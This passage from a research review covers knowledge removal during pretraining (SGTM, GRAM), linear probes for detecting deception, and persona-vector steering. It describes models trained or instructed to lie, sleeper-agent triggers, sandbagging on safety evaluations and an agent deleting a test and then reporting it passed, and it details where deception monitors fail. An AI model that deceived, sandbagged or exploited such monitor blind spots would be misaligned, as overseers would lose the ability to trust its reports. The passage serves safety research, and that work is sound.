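With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed the language almost as thoroughly as a perfect filter, and clearly more thoroughly than an ordinary filter that missed that 1%. As the unlabelled share grew, SGTM lost its effect more slowly than filtering did. However, the SGTM model's English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

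Shilov and colleagues measure what they call leakage, by which they mean how much the retain parameters learned from the unlabelled Spanish. (Elsewhere in this text, leakage means that removed knowledge appears in a model's answers.) They train ordinary models with varying amounts of Spanish and find the amount that gives the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model saw}}$$

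With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage, the second count divided by the first, is about 0.007. A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

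However, the model can easily distinguish Spanish from English because most Spanish words don't occur in English stories, whereas dangerous and harmless biology share most of their vocabulary. The hidden labels were also chosen at random, so the labelled stories still covered every kind of Spanish in the data.

### Why unlabelled examples end up in the right place

Shilov and colleagues propose that a self-reinforcing process directs unlabelled examples to the forget parameters, although no training rule does so. Labelled Spanish stories teach the forget parameters Spanish, while the retain parameters learn little or none. The model uses all its parameters on an unlabelled Spanish story, but the forget parameters already do most of the Spanish-specific processing. The story's gradient therefore mainly adjusts those parameters, which makes them more specialised for the next one.

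To test this, they took a model trained with perfect labels, switched off the masking and measured how strongly each example would change each set of parameters, relative to the set's size. Spanish stories mostly changed the forget parameters, and English stories mostly changed the retain parameters.

The measurement supports the explanation but leaves it incomplete. The retain parameters received updates of nearly the same size from both languages, which seems inconsistent with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The tested model had also been trained with perfect labels and had already separated the languages, so the experiment can't show how well that separation begins when many labels are missing.

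If the explanation is right, SGTM directly addresses the problem of a forget set that misses part of its target. The labelled examples only have to establish which parameters store the subject, and training then routes much of the unlabelled material there too. The same process could draw in harmless text on neighbouring subjects, as routing "California" also drew in "Oregon".

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

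The second experiment used labels with natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own classifier to assign each article one topic. The forget set was the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They labelled 10% of the rest as retain examples and left the other 90% unlabelled. An article on medicine may contain plenty of biology, so the biology label was certain to miss some biology content.

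They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on each kind of text. A penalty of 95% means that the model predicts that kind of text only as well as an ordinary one trained with 5% of the computation.

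| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. It also reduced general knowledge by as much as cutting the training computation by 6% would, or 5% in the paper's detailed breakdown. The filters have negative penalties on this measure because they replaced the removed articles with more text on other subjects. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the target.

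They interpret the middle column as a success, since SGTM learned less biology from the medical and environmental articles than the weak filter did, and kept more of the rest than the strict filter. But 38% is a large penalty in subjects that the method wasn't meant to remove. Some of it is unavoidable, because medicine depends on biology, and even the weak filter has a penalty of 7%. The other 31 points could be biology that SGTM correctly removed from those articles, or harmless medicine that ended up in the forget parameters. The loss on medical articles can't distinguish these explanations, but a test of medical questions that require little biology would help.

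One SGTM training run could also provide two models, the full model for trusted users and the reduced one for everyone else. With the standard settings, the full model is of little use because its penalty on biology is 85% even before the deletion. Letting biology articles update more of the shared parameters reduced that penalty to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

### How quickly biology comes back

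Shilov and colleagues then trained each reduced model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million biology tokens, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model and 13 million for the RMU model. By this measure, SGTM is about seven times as resistant to relearning as RMU, which one would expect if most of the biology knowledge was in the deleted parameters.

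The tie with strict filtering slightly overstates how well SGTM resists relearning. The SGTM model started with worse general knowledge, and a weaker model may take longer to learn anything. For a fairer comparison, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, at about the same level of general knowledge. SGTM then took about as long as weak filtering to relearn biology. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, so part of the knowledge had probably survived the deletion in a form that was easy to restore. The result still compares well with filtering, given that the SGTM model was trained on all the biology articles.

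### From Wikipedia biology to dual-use research

Wikipedia's biology articles cover topics such as ferns and songbirds, so removing knowledge of biology is only weak evidence that the method would remove weapons knowledge. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. They measured only how well a model predicts text. They also expect an SGTM model to use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, as models trained on filtered data do.

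*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the real problem with a related method, GRAM. It adds a small module to each layer of the model for each restricted subject, and developers can switch the modules on or off separately. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Most of the text on the first three came from research papers and reports. Each subject had only about 0.25% as much text as the general training data, far less than biology's share of Wikipedia.

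With complete labels, GRAM's results were close to those of separately filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between models with and without a subject widened as models grew. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of 800 million parameters with half of the training data unlabelled. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training computation needed to reach the same loss on the removed subjects, so lower is better. GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. This confirms on realistic text that routing works better than filtering when labels are missing. But a model that scores 0.60 has kept much of what it was supposed to lose, though some of that is general language ability that any model would have. The near-perfect results with Spanish are probably due in large part to how different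 the two languages are. Roland and colleagues consider absorption the likely reason for GRAM's advantage but say it still needs direct investigation.

Errors in real labels are also unlikely to be random. If every biology page written in everyday words goes unlabelled, as might happen with the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, the forget parameters may never learn to process such pages, and nothing would cause the model to store their content there. The Wikipedia experiment is mildly reassuring, because the biology inside medical articles is also systematically unlabelled, though those articles share much of their vocabulary with the labelled ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning with monitors that have systematic blind spots, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, it tests behaviour, so it doesn't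 settle whether routing can cope with systematic labelling errors for scientific knowledge.

Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on GRAM, says it has not used the method in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of leading models. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports this concern. With the data and unlearning methods held fixed, models that kept subjects more separate internally lost less of the knowledge they were meant to retain. Routing can encourage that separation during training, but someone still has to decide whether a paper on how a virus enters cells belongs with virology or with the medical knowledge that should be available to everyone.

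## Deception as a set of instructed lies

Reading a chatbot's answer isn't enough to tell whether it was deceptive, whereas a biologist can read a paper and decide whether it belongs with virology. If a chatbot says that a drug is safe when it isn't, the model may lack the right information, be following an instruction to lie, be playing a character in a story, or be trying to mislead the user. The words could be the same in every case. Researchers therefore rely heavily on lies that they instructed the model to tell, because the instruction gives them a basis for labelling the answer as deceptive.

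### A falsehood, a lie and an attempt to mislead

A false statement doesn't match the facts. Most of this research uses "lie" to mean a statement that the model represents as false. An attempt to mislead is aimed at a listener. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses "strategic deception" to mean systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

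Saying something false, saying something one takes to be false, and misleading someone can each occur without the others. A model whose training data ended before an election may name the wrong president without lying. A model writing a villain's dialogue may include statements it internally represents as false without misleading anyone. A seller can mislead a buyer using only true statements, for example by mentioning a car's new tyres but not its worn brakes.

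*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish lies from other false answers. If every false answer counted as a lie, a model would look more honest whenever it learned more facts. The benchmark, which has over 1,500 examples according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

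All of this work uses "belief" as shorthand. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it will do. This definition avoids any claim about consciousness, but it makes a single answer weak evidence of a belief.

### What the common datasets contain

Four kinds of material turn up again and again in deception datasets:

| Material | Example | Does the model represent the statement as false? | Is it trying to mislead someone? |
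|---|---|---|---|
| True and false sentences | "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa" | Probably, if it knows the fact | No, because researchers wrote the sentence |
| Answers given under orders to lie | Wrong answers to trivia questions the model can answer | Usually | Unclear, because it is following an instruction |
| Role-play | A secret service agent assures the president that a breached facility is secure | Unclear | The character is, but perhaps not the model |
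| Staged scenarios | A trading program acts on an insider tip, then reports to its boss | Probably | Possibly, if the model treats the scenario as real |

Instructing a model to lie produces the cleanest labels. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a large collection of honest and lying replies from open models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply in this collection counts as an instructed lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This rule excludes most honest mistakes. The collection also covers models trying to convince somebody of a false claim, models under pressure to withhold hazardous information, and models trained to keep a secret.

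Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a more varied set of instructed lies at the UK AI Security Institute. They paired each trivia question with one instruction encouraging honesty and another encouraging a lie. The dataset has about 5,000 examples and uses 64 instructions of each kind, covering motives such as pressure and role-play. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without such an instruction.

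Both datasets establish fairly well that the model had the right answer available. Neither establishes that it wanted anyone to believe the wrong one.

### From a pair of instructions to a score

The best-known probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, describes the method. The Apollo researchers take a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and place it after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. They then place it after the same instruction with "dishonest" in place of "honest". They insert the fact as though the model had written it, so the two responses are identical.

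They then record the activations $h$ at one layer for each token of the response, leaving out the last five. The text breaks off at about "The blue whale is the", before the sentence turns out true or false. A logistic regression learns to tell which instruction came first:

$$p(\text{dishonest} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the activations, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers score a new response by averaging the probe's output over the response's tokens. They can also try to remove the direction from the model.

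The training data for this probe are fragments of ordinary facts that follow an instruction to be dishonest, and they contain no lies. Apollo hypothesized that the instruction puts the model into a state that also occurs when it deceives someone without being told to.

A probe's score can flag a response as deceptive only after a threshold is chosen. Apollo's method sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary, harmless answers score above it. The detection rate is the share of deceptive responses that score above that threshold.

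AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the probe without a threshold (some papers shorten it to AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{deceptive}} > s_{\text{honest}})$$

Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, random scores would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the two kinds the wrong way round.

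According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Apollo reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The transfer is impressive because these tests are very different from the half-sentences about whales in the crude proxy dataset.

The detection rate has replicated less well. Apollo reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for individual tokens in the harmless answers, but the method called for averaging the scores within each answer first. With the correction, detection on Apollo's role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be higher, so the original one would have flagged more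 than 1% of the harmless answers. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Even at the intended false-alarm rate of 1%, most alarms would be false if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 73% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 1,070 alarms, of which 73 would be real. That may be fine for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it would be a poor basis for automatic action.

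### What else differs within a pair

Both members of each Apollo pair contain the same response, so its topic, length, tone and wording can't distinguish them. They differ in the instruction and in everything the instruction changes in the model, and an intention to deceive is only one of the possible changes.

When the model writes both answers in a pair, the answers differ in more ways. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. As a normal assistant, it cited "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus". As a conspiracy theorist, it said the government had obviously faked the landing. A probe could separate these answers by their tone or by the instruction to be a conspiracy theorist, without detecting whether either is true.

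Von Klinski and colleagues examined three less visible differences:

- **Obedience.** Many datasets ask the model to state a fact. A false statement is then also a failure to follow the request.
- **Likelihood.** Models usually give true answers a higher probability, so a probe may detect that an answer is unexpected.
- **The character's belief.** True answers normally agree with what the model's current character believes, and a probe may track the character instead of the facts.

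They built a test for each that reverses the usual relationship. In the obedience test, for example, the model must give its answer in square brackets. One reply to 7 + 6 is "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and the other is "[11]", which follows the rule but is wrong.

They also collected 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the ordinary version, the true answer follows the assistant's instructions and the false one follows the character's. In a stricter version, both follow the character's instructions, so those no longer reveal the label. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

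| What the probe was trained on | Each answer with its own instructions | Both with the character's instructions | Likelihood test | Character's belief test | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false sentences in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
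| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last column, each of the four earlier probes tended to rate the wrong sum as more honest than the right one, apparently because the wrong sum obeyed the formatting rule. The results for Apollo's instruction pairs also fell from good to slightly worse than chance when both answers came with the same instructions.

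How bad that second result is depends on the definition of deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the normal assistant's beliefs as a lie, even if the model is playing a character, because the user is misinformed either way. Apollo wanted to detect an intention to deceive. In the stricter version, the researchers inserted the true answer themselves, so the model's intentions need not differ between the true and false answers. The AUROC of 0.438 shows that the probe doesn't reliably detect known falsehoods, but it is weaker evidence about whether the probe detects a plan to deceive.

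The new probe shows that better data can fix much of this. Like the probe trained on true and false sentences, it is a simple linear probe, and two of its three topics come from the same datasets. The main addition is a set of questions that come with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For instance, a prompt tells the model to always answer "No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is then true but disobedient and unlikely, so a probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth.

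Its perfect scores on the reversed tests are unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with those confusions in mind. The results on the 15 characters are better evidence because flat-earthers and medieval physicians do not appear in the training data. The average AUROC never fell below 0.900 across all three models and both versions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a similar result. Truth probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the final layer, where probes trained only on compliant contexts scored near zero.

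The three reversed tests probably don't catch every confusion. On Gemma 4, another probe, developed by Cooney and colleagues, passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether one probe should cover all deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts that followed, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the facts, 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

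They interpret this as evidence that probes detect intent rather than content. But the result is less informative than it sounds, because each fact appears in both halves of a pair and only the instructions differ. Changing the facts was therefore never likely to change what separates the halves. The importance of the instructions fits equally well with a probe that detects something else they cause, such as obedience.

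Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, forgery and partial truths, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Apollo's original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using a separate sample, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

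The largest improvement, from 0.374 to 0.697, is on one of those ten datasets, a part of MASK with about 200 responses in which the model is pressured to lie about well-known facts. The best probe came from a pair whose dishonest instruction was "Give the more favorable or convenient answer, even if it's not accurate." Natarajan and colleagues identified this probe after seeing the results on that dataset, so someone choosing a probe in advance should not expect to reach 0.697.

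The improvement also looks larger because the starting AUROC, 0.374, is worse than guessing. Reversing the scores would give 0.626, and the specialised probe separates the two kinds of response only slightly better than that, though nobody would have known beforehand to reverse them. With so few responses, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way.

One example suggests why the original probe ranked responses backwards. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that it treats truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which fits the failures on the obedience test.

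Two further checks support specialised probes. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also had the model produce examples of each kind of deception. The probe for that kind beat Apollo's original probe in 12 of 16 cases, but it ranked among the top three in only eight. Many of the 16 probes give similar scores. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies have an average correlation of 0.85, so the full set probably detects well under 16 distinct things.

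In practice, it is hard to know which probe to use. Choosing one by its performance on half of a dataset requires labelled examples of the deception in question. Anyone with those examples could train a probe on them directly. When Natarajan and colleagues did so, AUROC reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, but such a probe might mostly learn the peculiarities of its dataset. The gap between 0.993 and 0.689 shows how much a test drawn from the same source as the training data can exaggerate a probe's performance.

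A model could also deceive by omission, for example by doing weaker work than it can and not saying so. Probably none of these training sets contains an example of this. The instructions for "concealment" and "partial truth" come closest, and one of them tells the model to omit relevant context. But the same short fact follows both the honest and the dishonest instruction, so the training data include an instruction to leave something out without any actual omission. The examples the model produced for testing may well contain omissions.

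### Labelling belief and intent

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. Without them, nobody can check whether a probe works on the behaviour that matters most. They describe three ways a label can be wrong.

A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice probably does so by reflex, without any plan to change what the user believes, much as an opossum fools a predator by playing dead. To test this, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts to what the user knows.

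A model may also treat the situation as fiction. In the secret service scenario from MASK, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the facility was secure, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But the reply began with the agent snapping to attention and went on to describe the character's expression and voice. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether MASK's instructions looked like ones they might meet in real use, and most found them much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When asked who had written them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have prompted some of that suspicion, but Gemini wrote the stage directions without being asked any such question.

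Finally, an instruction may change what the model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to talk out of that identity. But after a MASK scenario, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. If the instruction has changed the model's belief, its claim to be Qwen is false but isn't a lie, though a rule that compares answers across two contexts would label it as one.

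One setting in *Liars' Bench* pressures a model to avoid harm. It uses questions from WMDP, and an early version told the model that a right answer would help the user make a bioweapon. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model normally got the question right. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which looks more like an awkward refusal than an attempt to deceive. Kretschmar and colleagues have since toned down the wording.

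This setting also inherits WMDP's errors, so a reply labelled as a lie may be true if the marked answer is wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model without refusal training check the WMDP answers. It flagged 20% of questions as having the wrong answer marked, 8% as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having no right answer. Human spot checks found similar rates. Among Llama 3.3 70B's replies in *Liars' Bench*, the checking model flagged the marked answer for 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

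The estimate for WMDP may be too high, at least for biology. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions, which would have been hard if a fifth of them had the wrong answer marked as correct. The errors could be mostly in cybersecurity and chemistry, or the checking model could be wrong fairly often. Either way, disputes are much more common among the supposed lies, and a probe's measured accuracy in this setting depends on them.

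Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem. Detecting known falsehoods instead of intent makes examples easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes in that context. Written reasoning can give a clear label when a model states a plan to deceive, but relying on it would label every unstated plan as honest. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that carry out tasks, because a model's actions can contradict what it says. For example, a coding agent that reports a test as passed after deleting it leaves better evidence of deception than a chatbot that gives two different answers.

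### Lies that training put there

Cooney and colleagues tried to answer the objection about belief by training 13 models to lie and then checking that the models used the information they denied having. One kind of model acts as if it knows the user is a woman, but denies knowing this when asked. For example, when it translates a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine form of "went". On new questions of this sort, the versions based on Qwen 3.6 27B showed the intended assumption 78% of the time. An earlier open model trained to treat users as women still assumed a man in 23% of cases, so it is doubtful that its denials were lies.

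Probes did much worse on these models than on instructed lies. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that the probe correctly leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Cooney and colleagues trained the probes separately on each model. Their own probe asks the model whether it just lied and reads the activations at its answer:

| Probe | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
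|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up question ("did you lie?") | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it ranked responses clearly better than chance. But its threshold, set on ordinary chatbot answers, was wrong for these responses, and a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to correct it.

Training isn't the only reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model written instructions to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, Apollo's probe scored 0.50, no better than on the trained versions, so it seems not to detect this kind of lie at all. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the same instructed behaviour, so training seems to be responsible for that probe's drop.

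A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. The comparison favoured this detector, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the model's hidden belief. This bias is hard to avoid, because researchers need some way of detecting a lie to prove that a model believes something other than what it says, and the test will favour detectors that use the same evidence.

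Fine-tuned lie detectors, like probes, can transfer poorly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves. On new kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that had only been prompted, and larger prompted models often did better.

Probes have also detected behaviour that came from training. In 2024, Anthropic tested simple probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The AUROC was above 0.99, according to *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), although the contrast pairs contained no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour. One pair was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers yes and no. Smith and colleagues doubt that a sleeper agent is being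 strategically deceptive, since it may only be reacting to its trigger, but a developer would still want to know that the trigger had fired. A probe built from the same pair scored only 0.549 on the conspiracy theorists and other characters, so its success doesn't extend to falsehoods in general.

There is some evidence that detection gets easier as models improve. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors, including both probes, worked better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71), though this result covers only instructed lies.

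How good a probe must be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish using a probe as one of several auditing tools from using it to support a claim such as "this model does not have that goal". In an audit, a probe can be useful even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lying, because investigators can check its alarms by other means. To support a claim about a model's goals, a probe must make far fewer errors and be tested on data whose labels people trust, and current probes meet neither requirement.

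## Character traits as pairs of opposite prompts

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is about as hard to label as deception, because an answer that agrees with the user may be flattery or may simply be correct. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced a mostly automatic method for turning a written description of a trait into a direction in a model's activations. Several groups have since reused the method. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it most broadly, to 53 traits in two open models.

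### From a description to a direction

Zeng and colleagues describe a sycophantic model as one that defers too much to users' views, agrees regardless of the evidence and avoids honest pushback. The recipe expands such a description into three things:

- a pair of opposite instructions, one telling the model to show the trait and one telling it to do the reverse
- 40 questions that might bring the trait out, such as whether the model agrees that social media has made society shallower
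- a rubric that a second language model uses to score answers from 0 to 100

The model answers the questions under each instruction. Researchers record its activations at one layer, average them over each answer, then average over all the answers in each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

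Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the answers with and without the trait, and $h(x)$ is the average activation over answer $x$. This difference of means is a standard way to find such directions, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026).

Other papers vary the procedure. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions and keeps an answer only if the scoring model scores it at least 50 on both the trait and coherence. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) samples three answers to each of 40 questions.

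The recipe is easy to apply to a new trait because nobody has to write or label answers. But the instructions and the rubric come from the same description, so a form of sycophancy that it omits, such as praising bad work, may be missing from both. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) has a related problem. It tuned and tested its directions with the same tasks and scoring model, and it describes the result as a best case.

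### When a model refuses to provide examples

This method requires the model to misbehave on request. One of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to answer whenever its instructions contained the word "evil", so the set of evil answers was empty. This kind of dataset may therefore be hardest to build for a well-trained model.

Zeng and colleagues got their examples from a public variant of the same model, fine-tuned to put completing a request above honesty and consent. Its answers averaged 56 for evil under the evil instruction and 4 under the opposite instruction. When they added the resulting direction to the original model's activations, that model's answers scored up to 62 for evil.

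The scores in the evil set had a standard deviation of 41, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 100, so the set probably mixed very evil answers with harmless ones. It still worked, and the reason may be that averaging tolerates this kind of error. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers in $D^+$ are no different from those in $D^-$, the difference of means shrinks from $v$ to $(1-\varepsilon)v$ but keeps the same direction. Random labelling errors therefore do little harm here, although systematic errors can change the direction.

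### What else separates the two sets of answers

Both sets answer the same questions, so the topic mostly cancels out. Some contrast pairs are much less closely matched. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives an example that pairs drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about the quarter. Those prompts also differ in medium and audience.

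Even when the questions are identical, an instruction to be sycophantic may also make answers warmer or shorter, and the difference of means will include any such change that holds on average. Instructed flattery, like an instructed lie, may also differ internally from a habit the model learned in training.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait directions while the model played various characters, and found that the direction for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed depending on the character. These differences corresponded to how well probes worked and how steering changed behaviour. A direction taken from the default assistant may therefore be least reliable once a model has stopped behaving like the default assistant, which is when a developer would most want a warning. Anthropic describes work on an "Assistant Axis" that tracks whether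 a model is still in its usual character, which could complement trait directions.

### Monitoring, steering and ablation

Once researchers have scaled $v$ to length one, they can do three things with it. For activations $x$:

$$\text{monitoring: } s = x \cdot v \qquad \text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha v \qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

The score $s$, called the projection, measures how far the activations extend along the direction. Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction to the activations, or subtracts it if $\alpha$ is negative, whether or not the trait was present. Ablation removes whatever component the activations already have along the direction.

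When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B at the highest strength towards each set of traits, the average score rose by 21 points for 19 general traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, but by only 4 for nine traits of a good task assistant, such as resourcefulness. The model already showed those nine strongly, so their scores had little room to rise.

Strengthening a trait by adding $v$ is weak evidence that ablating $v$ would remove it. Adding $v$ can trigger a behaviour that has several possible causes, but removing $v$ stops the behaviour only if it depends on $v$. Zeng and colleagues left out negative steering and comparisons with random directions, and they say their results are about behaviour and do not identify a mechanism.

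Steering has side effects too. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, some directions hardly produced the trait or made the text incoherent, even at the best layer and strength. Directions can also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues steered towards two traits at once for all 171 pairs of the general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. The directions may overlap, or the combined steering may be too strong.

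### How much an imperfect direction leaves behind

An invented example with only two dimensions shows what happens when the direction is slightly wrong. Suppose the direction from the contrast pairs is $v = (1, 0)$, while the trait that people worry about really lies along $t = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one. When the trait is fully active, $x = t$, and ablation gives

$$x' = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.6 \times (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$$

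After ablation, a monitor that measures the projection on $v$ reads zero, but the activations still have 80% of their original length, all of it from the trait. Ablation removes everything along $v$, so the monitor would read zero for any input, and the reading is no evidence that the trait is gone.

The share of the length left behind is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c = v \cdot t$ is the similarity. A similarity of 0.9 leaves 44% of the length, and 0.99 still leaves 14%. This share doesn't determine how much of the behaviour survives, because the later layers might use all of what is left or none of it.

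The same ablation also damages something else. In this example, $v$ is a mixture of the trait and a harmless property, say a warm tone, that lies along $w = (0.8, -0.6)$:

$$(1, 0) = 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 \times (0.8, -0.6)$$

Ablating $v$ turns the warm-tone vector $w$ into $(0, -0.6)$, which shortens it by 40%, while the trait vector shortens by only 20%. Contrast pairs that differ more in tone than in sycophancy would have this effect.

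### Gender in word vectors

Researchers met this problem years earlier in a simpler setting. Older language software represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector. It learned these vectors from the words that tend to occur near each word, and they picked up stereotypes. For example, if "he" was paired with "doctor", arithmetic on the vectors might pair "she" with "midwife".

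*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) used pairs of words such as "she" and "he" to define a gender direction in word vectors, and removed it from words that should be gender-neutral. People then rated analogies generated from the vectors. Before the removal, ten raters called the midwife and doctor analogy biased, and at least 15 analogies got eight or more such votes. Afterwards, only the analogy pairing "hostess" with "bartender" got that many.

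The debiasing succeeded by the measure used to define the problem. But Gonen and Goldberg (2019) concluded in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this kind of debiasing mostly hid the bias, because they could still recover the gender groupings from the distances between the supposedly neutral words.

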